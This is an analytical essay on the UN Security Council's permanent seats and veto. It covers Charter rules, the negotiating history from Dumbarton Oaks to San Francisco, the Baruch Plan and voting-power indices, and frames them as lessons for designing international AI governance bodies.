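# Permanent seats and the veto in the UN Security Council, and their lesson for AI institutions

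## What do permanent seats and the veto give the five states that hold them?

The United Nations Security Council is the fifteen-member body through which the UN can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. Five states sit on it permanently: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a place, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each permanent member also holds a veto, so its vote against a substantive draft resolution defeats the draft, however many other members support it. The five obtained these rights at the UN's founding in 1945, and nobody can take the rights away without their agreement.

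Anyone who designs an international body for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) faces a similar choice about whether to give some states permanent seats or vetoes. Most of the computing power that trains and runs AI systems is in a few states, above all the United States and China, and those states could ask for such privileges as a condition of joining. Whether they should get them depends partly on how the privileges have worked at the UN.

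### What the Council can do

Members of the United Nations give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf (Article 24 of the Charter, the UN's founding treaty). They also promise to accept and carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39), it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it can take military action (Article 42). The target state has little legal defence, because the Charter's protection for domestic affairs does not extend to enforcement under Chapter VII, and Charter obligations take precedence over those in any other treaty (Article 103).

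The General Assembly may discuss almost anything, but on questions of peace it can only make recommendations. Under Article 12, it cannot make even these about a dispute that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. Its main binding power is over money, since it approves the UN budget and decides how much each member pays. A state that wants to obtain or block a binding order against another state therefore has to do so through the Council.

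Every member has one vote in the Assembly, but the Council has a control asymmetry, a rule that gives some members of an organisation more say over its decisions than others. Part of this asymmetry comes from the permanent seat itself, and the rest comes from the veto. Article 23 of the Charter names the five permanent members and sets no end date or conditions for keeping their seats. The Assembly chooses the other members and is supposed to weigh their contribution to peace and their geographical spread. These elected members cannot stand again immediately after their terms end. A permanent member can therefore vote on every question in every year, while most other states spend most years off the Council.

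### Procedure and substance

The veto comes from Article 27 of the UN Charter, although the Charter doesn't use the word. Each Council member has one vote. A decision on a procedural matter needs any nine votes in favour. A decision on "all other matters", usually called substantive matters, also needs nine, but these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". If one of the five votes against a substantive draft, it fails. All five have used this power, according to the United Nations page *Voting System*.

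A permanent member cannot veto a discussion, because putting an item on the agenda is a procedural matter, as are the order of items and the adjournment of a meeting. In January 2022 the United States asked for a public meeting on the Russian troops massing at Ukraine's border, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Russia and China voted against, three members abstained, and the meeting went ahead with ten votes in favour. In December 2017 China failed for the fourth year running to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2018). *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 32 procedural votes in that period, nineteen of them over the agenda.

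Permanent members also have no advantage when they want a meeting. In March 2024 Russia asked the Council to discuss NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Nobody voted against, but only three members voted in favour, so the meeting did not take place.

If the decision on whether a matter is procedural is itself substantive, a permanent member can use its veto twice, first to stop the Council from classing a proposal as procedural and then to defeat the proposal. Diplomats call this the double veto. Its basis is a 1945 statement by the four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference in San Francisco. France also joined the statement. Under it, any decision on whether a matter is procedural needs the concurring votes of the permanent members. The statement also treats a decision to investigate a dispute as substantive, on the grounds that an investigation may start a chain of events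 that ends in enforcement.

The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of how the Council applied the article up to 1954, describes how this worked in May 1948. The Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes. It was considering a draft to set up a sub-committee to hear evidence on events in Czechoslovakia. Eight members voted to treat the draft as procedural and two voted against, one of them a permanent member. The French president of the Council ruled that the draft was substantive because a permanent member had voted against treating it as procedural. Four elected members challenged him, and six members voted to overrule him, one short of the seven needed. The draft then failed, with nine votes in favour and two against.

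Two years later the same tactic failed. In September 1950 Ecuador proposed inviting the People's Republic of China to a debate on Taiwan. The rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which then held China's seat, voted against treating the invitation as procedural. Nine members voted in favor, and the Council's British president ruled that the invitation was procedural. When the Chinese delegate objected, the president put the challenge to a vote. No member raised a hand to support it, oppose it or abstain, so the ruling stood.

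Members never agreed on whether the San Francisco statement was binding. One permanent member argued that it bound all five, while some elected members replied that it was not part of the Charter and could not bind the rest of the UN. In 1949 the General Assembly tried to reduce the doubt about which decisions were procedural. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* notes that the Assembly's resolution 267 (III) recommended a list of decisions for the Council to treat as procedural. The list had 35 categories, but a recommendation could not oblige the permanent members to agree. The United Nations study records five votes on classification, and a permanent member's negative vote decided three of them. The double veto looks more like a claim than a settled right, since its success depends on who is presiding and how hard the other members push back.

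### Abstaining, staying away and standing aside

Since its early days, the Council has let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter's requirement of "the concurring votes of the permanent members", read literally, would mean that all five must vote in favour. In April 1946 the Soviet delegate announced that he would abstain on a resolution about Spain because voting against it would block it, and the Council declared the resolution adopted. By 1954 the Council had taken 64 apparently substantive decisions with at least one permanent member abstaining.

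A permanent member can let a resolution pass without endorsing it by abstaining. South Africa challenged this practice when the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on its continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The judges disagreed in their *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*. The Council had followed the practice consistently, the UN's members had generally accepted it, and a permanent member that wanted to block a resolution had "only to cast a negative vote".

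A resolution can also pass with no permanent member in favour. This was impossible before the enlargement of 1965, when the Council had six elected members and a resolution needed seven votes. The enlargement added four elected members and raised the threshold to nine. In December 1973 the ten elected members passed resolution 344, on a Middle East peace conference, while four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes a vote in which France was the only permanent member in favour.

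A permanent member can veto a resolution only by attending and voting against it, so absence counts much like abstention. From January to August 1950, the Soviet Union boycotted the Council over who should represent China. During the boycott, the Council adopted its resolutions on the invasion of South Korea. The Soviet Union called them illegal because, in its view, two permanent members had been missing. Other members answered that an absent state had not cast a negative vote, and the resolutions stood.

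Article 27 requires any member, permanent or elected, that is a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council takes decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional bodies. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of aggression may veto sanctions against itself. The International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that the duty to abstain applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and that the members concerned are parties to it. The duty has since largely fallen into disuse.

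### Three votes and what follows them

Suppose that all fifteen members take part.

| In favour | Against | Abstaining | Substantive resolution | Procedural motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1, a permanent member | 0 | Fails | Passes |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails | Fails |

A draft resolution that needs nine votes fails at 14 to 1 if the negative vote comes from a permanent member, but passes if it comes from an elected member. At 9 to 0 with six abstentions, it passes even if all five permanent members abstain. At 8 to 0, it fails without a veto because it is one vote short.

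The last case matters because it shows that the veto is not the only way to block the Council. Any seven members can defeat a draft by withholding their support. The veto lets a single permanent member stop a decision but gives it no power to make one. Even if all five permanent members support a draft, they need the votes of four elected members to pass it.

How much a state gains by blocking a decision depends on the default outcome, which is what happens under the rules when a body fails to reach a decision. In the Council the default is usually the status quo. The Council imposes no sanctions and sends no peacekeepers, which suits a state that likes things as they are. Sometimes, though, the default is a change. The Syrian resolution of January 2020 extended permission to bring aid through two border crossings. Without an extension, such a permission runs out, so deadlock favours any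 state that wants it to end.

A state also has to consider its outside option, which is what it can obtain alone or through another body if it does not join an organisation or later leaves. The Charter leaves some room for both. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Article 52 allows regional organisations to deal with security problems, although Article 53 generally requires the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action. These provisions are worth more to a strong state with allies than to a weak one that relies mainly on the Council. The strong state loses less from a deadlock or from leaving, so it can bargain harder.

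### Members, leaders and the Charter itself

Besides sanctions and war, the veto covers UN membership. The General Assembly admits new states, but only on the Council's recommendation, which the Council has treated as a substantive matter and therefore subject to veto. In the UN's first decade, negative votes by permanent members kept out Italy, Japan, Ireland and Portugal, among others, although each had the seven votes then needed. Suspension and expulsion also require the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member that persistently broke the Charter could veto its own expulsion.

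The Assembly likewise appoints the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, on the Council's recommendation. In 1981 China vetoed a third term for Kurt Waldheim sixteen times, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *End the UNSC control on picking the next UN chief*. Council members now do much of the selection through informal polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A "discourage" from a permanent member is a warning of a veto. In the mid-October 2026 poll, all seven candidates to succeed António Guterres received at least one such warning, according to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026).

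By the start of December the contest was still stuck. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General Race Deadlocks* (2026), an item on a news aggregator, gives the figures for the tenth poll. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven votes in favour, more than the nine she needed, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates was down to one opponent among the five, but she had only eight votes in favour, so she would have failed even without that opponent. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The Charter doesn't provide for an acting Secretary-General, so the post will be empty by default if no one has been appointed by then.

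Each permanent member can also block changes to the veto itself. Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly's members, and then ratification by two-thirds of all UN members, including every permanent member. Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can veto the meeting. But any change the conference recommends needs the same ratification as an amendment under Article 108, including by all five permanent members.

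This means a permanent member can lose its veto only with its own consent. Even if 192 of the UN's 193 members ratified an amendment abolishing the veto, the veto would remain if the one holdout were a permanent member. A permanent member that abstains in the Council does not block a resolution, but it can block an amendment by doing nothing, because ratification requires a positive act under each state's own constitution. The amendment cannot take effect if the member's government never submits it to parliament, or if the parliament never votes on it.

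## Why did the founders of the United Nations accept a veto for five states?

The diplomats who designed the Security Council wanted to avoid the mistakes of the League of Nations, the peace organisation that began work in 1920. Almost every League member had a veto, because Article 5 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, required all members present to agree on most decisions in both the small Council and the full Assembly. In *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, the lawyer Robert James (2023) counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, its vote alone blocked a Council resolution against it.

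The United States never joined the League, although its president, Woodrow Wilson, had proposed it. The Covenant's drafters chose unanimity partly to head off opposition in the US Senate, but the senators objected to Article 10, in which members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence. This promise applied without any vote, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge argued that it would take away Congress's power to declare war. In November 1919, 35 of the 49 Republican senators were ready to accept the treaty with an added statement that Congress could make the country withdraw. Wilson refused, and the treaty won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed.

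In *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough study for the research organisation Forethought, Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that Congress rejected the League of Nations because it lacked a veto. That can't be right as stated, since the United States would have had one. The senators feared a duty to fight that no American vote could stop. The planners of the 1940s therefore had two problems, too many vetoes in the League and too little congressional control over American troops. Giving a veto only to the great powers dealt with both.

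### The American drafts and Dumbarton Oaks

President Franklin Roosevelt had campaigned for the League of Nations in 1920 and lost. During the Second World War he imagined "four policemen", the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, keeping the peace together. A State Department team under Leo Pasvolsky turned this idea into drafts. In the autumn of 1943, both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international organisation.

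The draft that reached Roosevelt on 29 December 1943 left the veto undecided. According to James, it would require a simple majority for procedural questions and two-thirds for most others. For disputes and the use of force, it offered a choice between a three-quarters majority and the unanimity of the four permanent members. Under either option, a state that was a party to the dispute would not vote. The drafters told the president that they had reached no definite conclusions on several crucial questions.

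The four governments negotiated over the draft at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not at war with Japan and would not negotiate with China, which was, so the Americans and British met the Soviet delegation first and the Chinese afterwards. They agreed on most of the future Charter. On 21 September, the American negotiator Edward Stettinius wrote in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944) that his side worried most about whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute to which it was a party, since it could then veto any action against itself.

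Washington and London refused. Roosevelt had already appealed to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, through his ambassador in Moscow on 8 September, according to the U.S. State Department's *Roosevelt Papers* (1944). Stalin answered six days later that the Council must work on the principle of unanimity among the four leading powers. *Stettinius Diary* records that Andrei Gromyko, Stalin's ambassador in Washington, indicated that he could give way on everything else. According to a U.S. State Department record of the talks, the Americans warned Gromyko that the whole project might be in danger without agreement on this point. Neither side moved, and the published proposals left the Council's voting procedure open.

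But all four governments wanted some veto. James stresses this point, which contradicts the common account that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant democracies. The governments disagreed over whether a great power had to abstain from voting on a dispute to which it was a party. Britain and the United States could accept such a rule because they expected to have friends on the Council. The Soviet Union expected to have almost none, and it remembered that the League had expelled it in 1939 for attacking Finland.

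### The bargain at Yalta

American opinion was shifting before the leaders met. On 8 January 1945 Roosevelt told Pasvolsky he still worried that the Council might decide a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote.

At Yalta in February, Stalin said he would protect the rights of small states but would never let them judge the acts of the great powers. He thought it ridiculous that Albania should have an equal vote with the three powers that had won the war. *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* (Pérez Gil, 2026), which defends the veto, quotes these exchanges from the American minutes. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, sided with Stalin on voting because he thought everything depended on the three powers agreeing. His foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, objected that the smaller countries and the British public would not accept it,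 and Churchill told him in front of the Americans that he disagreed entirely.

On 6 February the Americans proposed a compromise, whose text appears in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945). It later became the voting rule in Article 27, with its veto on everything except procedure. A party to a dispute would have to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully, so a great power could still veto sanctions or force against itself. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the proposal the next day.

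Moscow gave up its vote in its own disputes at the conciliation stage, and Washington gave up the principle it had warned Gromyko could decide the fate of the whole organisation. Washington's compromise despite that warning is a reason for caution about later warnings of the same kind.

### Twenty-two questions at San Francisco

The founding conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945. The sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) had agreed on the Yalta formula, but the other delegations had not and could not tell exactly what it covered. When a committee took up the subject on 17 May, New Zealand asked the sponsors which decisions were subject to the veto. Only Britain's delegate, Alexander Cadogan, replied. He gave his personal opinion that a permanent member could stop the Council from making recommendations or decisions about a dispute, but not from investigating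 it. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, answered that on a strict reading the veto covered the investigation as well.

Evatt was the veto's most persistent critic, but he accepted that it might be necessary for sanctions and the use of force, where the great powers had to stay united. He opposed a veto over peaceful settlement. In the phrase that James quotes, Australia did not mind "a veto in a shooting-match" but objected to one on "a talking match". Evatt pointed out that, under the formula, a great power that was not a party to a dispute could prevent mediation that both parties and the other ten members of the Council wanted. He also objected that the great powers could block every future amendment, which made their veto permanent.

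Fourteen other delegations strongly supported the Australian view on peaceful settlement, including those of Canada, Brazil, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from two Australian ministers to acting prime minister Ben Chifley, lists only nine opponents, including the four sponsors. South Africa said it would vote for the formula to keep the great powers together, not because of its merits. France took the same position, although it had proposed amendments that would have limited the veto to binding decisions.

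On 22 May the smaller states submitted a questionnaire to the sponsors. The Australian ministers counted 22 questions in it, and James counts 23. The questions included which actions required the votes of all the permanent members and who would decide whether a question was procedural. The sponsors had trouble answering because they disagreed among themselves. On 1 June the Soviet delegation told its partners that the veto applied even to the discussion of a dispute, as Forde and Evatt reported three days later. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.–U.S.S.R. Conversations* records a meeting in which Stettinius, by now secretary of state, told Gromyko that Roosevelt had never agreed to this.

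Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April, had sent the adviser Harry Hopkins to Moscow to talk about Poland. On 6 June Hopkins raised the veto with Stalin, who asked Molotov to explain the issue, called it insignificant and accepted the American position. Gromyko confirmed the change in San Francisco the next day. Stettinius later wrote that the conference would have failed to found the United Nations if Stalin had supported Molotov. James suspects that Stalin was willing to concede because he had got what he wanted in Poland.

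With that settled, the sponsors issued their joint statement of 7 June, on which the double veto rests, without answering the questions one by one. They mainly argued, in the text reprinted in the United Nations study of Article 27, that the permanent members bore the chief responsibility for peace and could not be expected to act on a decision with which they had not agreed. They added that the veto was no new right, because permanent members of the League Council had always had one, and that the new Council could act more easily than the League's because elected members would no longer have individual vetoes. The smaller states could reply that this comparison left out the veto they themselves had held in the League.

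### The Australian amendment

Australia still put to the vote its amendment to remove the veto from the Council's mediation and conciliation work. Evatt did not expect to win. On 11 June he cabled Chifley that an amendment needed a two-thirds majority and that "under great pressure most countries will yield" and hope for improvement later (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945). He said he would take the protest as far as it could logically go without endangering the Charter.

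The sponsors' warnings had become blunt. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, told the committee that its members could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he remarked that the United States could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia. The great powers could fall back on such an alliance if the Charter failed, while few of the other delegations had a comparable alternative.

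The amendment failed in the early hours of 13 June.

| Vote on the Australian amendment | Delegations |
|---|---|
| In favour | 10 |
| Against | 20 |
| Abstaining | 15 |
| Absent | 5 |

New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba voted with Australia. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position. In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), the cable he sent minutes after the vote, Evatt called the result remarkable evidence that the conference approved of the Australian view. This was a generous reading, since Australia had lost by two to one. Even if all fifteen abstainers had voted in favour, the count would have been 25 to 20, well short of two-thirds, so Australia would also have needed votes from states that opposed it.

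It is hard to say how far pressure explains the vote. In a lecture at Harvard two years later, Evatt said that there had been "plenty of hatchet-men around the committees" trying to influence votes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous* (1947). But when the General Assembly debated the veto in 1946, several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure, according to a record of the debate held by the National Library of New Zealand. Both accounts may be biased, because Evatt had a defeat to explain and the delegates would have been embarrassed to admit giving in.

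The committee approved the voting formula itself by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against it. James dates the vote to 20 June.

### The conference that never met

Since the veto also covered amendments, the smaller states asked for a chance to revisit the bargain. They got a promise in Article 109 of the Charter that if no review conference had taken place before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then approve it, with no veto. Truman told the closing session that the Charter had "not been poured into a fixed mold" and that changing conditions would require adjustments.

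Some states did not want to wait ten years, and in 1946 Cuba proposed a general conference to revise the Charter, aimed mainly at the veto. A large majority of members disliked the veto, but the Soviet Union and its allies treated any proposal for revision as a threat to the UN's existence, according to the same National Library of New Zealand record. The United States also opposed a hasty amendment and preferred to learn from experience what the Charter could become. The Assembly settled for a resolution asking the permanent members not to let their veto obstruct the Council. It passed on 13 December 1946 by 36 votes to 6 with nine abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Voting procedure in the Security Council* (1946). China was one of the states that abstained.

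The Charter scheduled only a decision in 1955 on whether to hold a review conference, although Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the conference itself was scheduled for that year. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should meet "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to propose a date. The Council agreed in December, with the Soviet Union voting against and France abstaining. The committee never settled on a date and stopped meeting in 1967, and the conference did not take place.

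The promise was weak in any case, because Article 109 put the burden on the veto's critics. If members failed to agree on a conference, the veto continued, and if they held one, every permanent member still had to ratify whatever it proposed. A sunset clause, which ends a privilege on a set date unless members renew it, would have made the permanent members ask the others for an extension.

### Which parts of the bargain could have been different?

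James argues that the number of vetoes, the states that held them and the range of decisions they covered were "anything but inevitable". Van der Merwe and Hadshar think that some veto was close to inevitable but that France's seat was highly contingent, though their note rests on about twenty hours of work without expert review. The two accounts conflict less than James's title suggests, because he concedes that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and shows only that the particular set of privileges that came out of San Francisco was avoidable.

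The evidence on the American side is strong but comes mostly from people who liked the veto. Truman wrote in his memoirs that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican in the delegation, was "thrilled" that the veto was so conservative from a nationalist standpoint. The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. We can't tell from that margin how many senators would have voted against a Charter with a weaker veto, and nobody tried to find out. But the Senate had rejected the League over a duty to fight, so it is hard to believe that two-thirds of senators would have let a foreign majority order American troops into action.

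Stalin insisted in September 1944, in a letter to Roosevelt that December and again at Yalta that the Soviet Union be able to block enforcement against itself. He gave way twice on lesser points, first on whether a party to a dispute could vote during its peaceful settlement, and then on whether the veto could prevent discussion. James quotes the journalist James Reston, who wrote in 1946 that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

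These records suggest that the United States would not accept a veto over discussion and that the Soviet Union would not accept enforcement against itself. The veto also covered much that neither the Senate nor Stalin clearly needed as a condition of joining, including conciliation and the admission of new members. The argument that a great power should not have to fight without its consent does not explain why it should be able to stop mediation between two other states. The sponsors' worry that early steps could lead to force was real, but the Council would have needed a separate vote to move from mediation to force, and any permanent member could have vetoed it.

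Amendments are a harder case. If two-thirds of the members could amend the Charter without the great powers, they could abolish the veto once those powers had joined. A state that insists on a veto therefore has a reason to insist on protecting it, though that reason does not require permanent protection. The founders could have protected the veto for a fixed period, or protected only the veto over enforcement and left the rest open to amendment by two-thirds of the members. Australia also tried and failed to change the amendment rule at San Francisco. Evatt later complained, in the cable *Evatt to Bruce* (1945), that British delegates had abandoned the common ground reached in London on both peaceful settlement and amendments.

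Nobody tested whether the sponsors would have refused to join over these wider powers. The smaller states wanted a UN more than they wanted a narrower veto, and the great powers knew it, so they could threaten to leave with little risk of having to do so. The argument that the great powers would not have joined without a veto is convincing for enforcement, but much less so for everything else the veto came to cover.

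The choice of states was even less fixed. China got its seat because the United States wanted a counterweight in Asia. China was militarily weak and facing both a foreign invasion and an internal conflict, but its ambassador had signed the Moscow Declaration of October 1943 with the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and from then on it counted as one of the four powers. For a while, Roosevelt also urged a seat for Brazil. According to James, Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the United States.

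France was the last of the five to join. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals of October 1944, printed in the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, gave it a permanent seat only "in due course". Before San Francisco, the French government signalled that it would not take the seat and presented itself as a champion of the smaller states. Stettinius courted the French government, and it changed its mind. One of its diplomats cabled home that the veto might stop the Council from "meddling unduly" in French affairs, which then included a colonial empire. Accounts differ on why Britain wanted France as a permanent member. According to James, Britain wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union and a second colonial power, while van der Merwe and Hadshar say it wanted a counterweight to American influence in the West. Since the proposals had already offered France a seat, the main uncertainty was whether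 it would accept. When it did, the smaller states lost their strongest potential ally, and the campaign against the veto gradually collapsed.

### The Baruch Plan

The Charter had been in force for less than eight months when the United States proposed an exception to the veto. Delegates had signed it before the first atomic test and six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. In January 1946 the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Council's members plus Canada, to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946.

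Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards. It would license and inspect all other atomic work. States that seized its plants or built bombs in secret would face swift punishment, and no permanent member could veto the punishment to protect itself or an ally. The veto would remain for everything else the Council did. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working.

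The Soviet Union rejected both the order of the steps and the loss of the veto. Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, and only then introduce controls. He insisted that the Security Council's voting rules stay unchanged. In Moscow's view, the American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors and let a majority friendly to Washington decide punishments, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. The same fear of isolation had shaped the Soviet position at Dumbarton Oaks, but now the United States also had an atomic monopoly.

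The American position had changed more. In 1945 US senators had treated the veto as essential to national sovereignty. In 1946, as the only atomic power and with most of the UN's members on its side, the United States had little to fear from majority decisions on atomic violations. Its delegates struggled to argue consistently. Later that year Connally told the General Assembly that any Council decision against the determined opposition of permanent members "would mean war, not peace". If he was right, removing the veto could make it lawful to punish a great power without making it any less dangerous.

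The Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for controlling atomic energy on 22 June 1948. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's timeline dates the veto to 30 December 1946, but that day's vote took place in the Atomic Energy Commission, where no state had a veto. Ten members approved a report based on the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission sent its report to the Security Council, and talks continued for another year and a half without agreement. In the June 1948 vote, nine Council members supported a draft to approve the Commission's reports, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November, but it could not bind the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Assembly dissolved the Commission in January 1952.

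## How much voting power do the permanent members hold?

The delegates at San Francisco fought over the veto without any way to measure how much power it gave. Nine years later, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, showed how to calculate each member's power from the voting rules alone. Other researchers have since proposed rival measures. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) notes that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected member on one index, 10 times on another and 2.5 times on a third. Critics and defenders of the Council therefore have reason to quote different figures.

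The standard calculations ignore abstention and assume that a resolution passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) writes this rule without mentioning a veto. Each permanent member gets seven votes, each elected member gets one, and a resolution needs 39. Four permanent members and all ten elected members together have only 38. A member's power depends on how often its votes change the result, so these weights don't imply that a permanent member has seven times the power of an elected one.

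### Two ways to count

For the Shapley-Shubik index, imagine that the members come out in support of a resolution one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support gives the resolution enough votes to pass. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal:

Shapley-Shubik index of member i = sum of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over every group of s other members that would lose without member i and win with it. The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

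An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the nine other elected members have already joined. There are 84 ways to choose those three, and in each case eight members join before the elected member and six join after. The elected member's index is therefore 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, or 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.9%, which leaves 98.1% for the permanent members, or 19.6% each. The gap is so wide because a resolution cannot pass until the last permanent member joins, and in 98.1% of the orders at least four elected members have already joined by then.

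The Penrose-Banzhaf index drops the idea of an order. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it separately in 1965. It treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it:

Chance that member i decides the result = (winning groups to which i is critical) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

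Normalised Banzhaf index of member i = (winning groups to which i is critical) / (the same count added up over all members)

The Council has 848 winning groups. A permanent member is critical to all of them, while an elected member is critical to only the 84 in which exactly three other elected members vote yes. The counts for all fifteen members add up to 5,080. A permanent member therefore holds 848/5,080, or 16.7%, of the voting power, and an elected member holds 84/5,080, or 1.65%.

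The third index in Abe's comparison, the Deegan-Packel index, counts only winning groups that need every member's vote. In the Council, each of these groups has five permanent and four elected members, and the index gives all nine an equal share of the credit. Every permanent member is in all of these groups and each elected member is in 40% of them, so a permanent member scores 2.5 times as high as an elected one.

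*The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) draws a common distinction between the two older indices. Banzhaf's index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, while Shapley and Shubik's index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Sanctions and peacekeeping mandates are mostly not prizes to divide, so Banzhaf's ratio of 10 to 1 seems the better guide to influence over Council decisions. Shapley and Shubik's ratio of 105 to 1 may better indicate how much a member could demand in return for its vote.

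### The power to act

Indices of this kind share out power among the members but do not show how easily the body as a whole can decide anything. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure for that:

Power of a body to act = (winning groups) / 2ⁿ

Security Council resolutions subject to the veto pass in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, or 2.6%. The veto accounts for nearly all of the difficulty in passing them. If every member tosses a coin, at least four of the ten elected members vote yes 83% of the time, but all five permanent members do so only once in 32 times. Procedural motions, which need any nine votes, pass in 30.4% of combinations. The Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers vote, has no permanent members but requires majorities of both states and population. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council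 of the European Union*, put the share of combinations that pass there at 13.2%.

Coleman also separated the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. By voting no, a permanent member could defeat all 848 winning combinations, while an elected member could defeat 84, or about 10%. Of the 31,920 combinations that fail, a permanent member could reverse only 848, or 2.7%, by voting yes.

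The same formulas show how past enlargement changed voting power and how further enlargement could change it. The last two rows of the table are for a 25-seat Council that needs 14 votes. Several reform plans from 2005 proposed a Council of about that size.

| Council | Power to act | Shapley-Shubik: with veto / without | Normalised Banzhaf: with veto / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 seats, 5 vetoes, 7 votes needed (before 1965) | 2.8% | 19.7% / 0.22% | 18.1% / 1.59% |
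| 15 seats, 5 vetoes, 9 votes needed (today) | 2.6% | 19.6% / 0.19% | 16.7% / 1.65% |
| 25 seats, 5 vetoes, 14 votes needed | 2.3% | 19.5% / 0.12% | 14.4% / 1.39% |
| 25 seats, 11 vetoes, 14 votes needed | 0.05% | 9.1% / 0.0001% | 9.0% / 0.04% |

The enlargement of 1965 raised the number of elected members from six to ten, but the permanent members' combined Shapley-Shubik power fell only from 98.7% to 98.1%. As a group, the elected members gained power on both the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes from the Banzhaf index that each elected member gained individually too. On the Shapley-Shubik index, however, each one's share fell, because the group's small gain was split among more members.

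Adding seats without vetoes would again change little, but each new veto would roughly halve the Council's power to act. With eleven vetoes, all the holders would vote yes once in 2,048 times, and the Council's power to act would be about a fiftieth of what it is now. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle?*, assume that a 25-seat Council would need 15 votes and get similar results, with the power to act at 1.8% for five vetoes and 0.05% for eleven.

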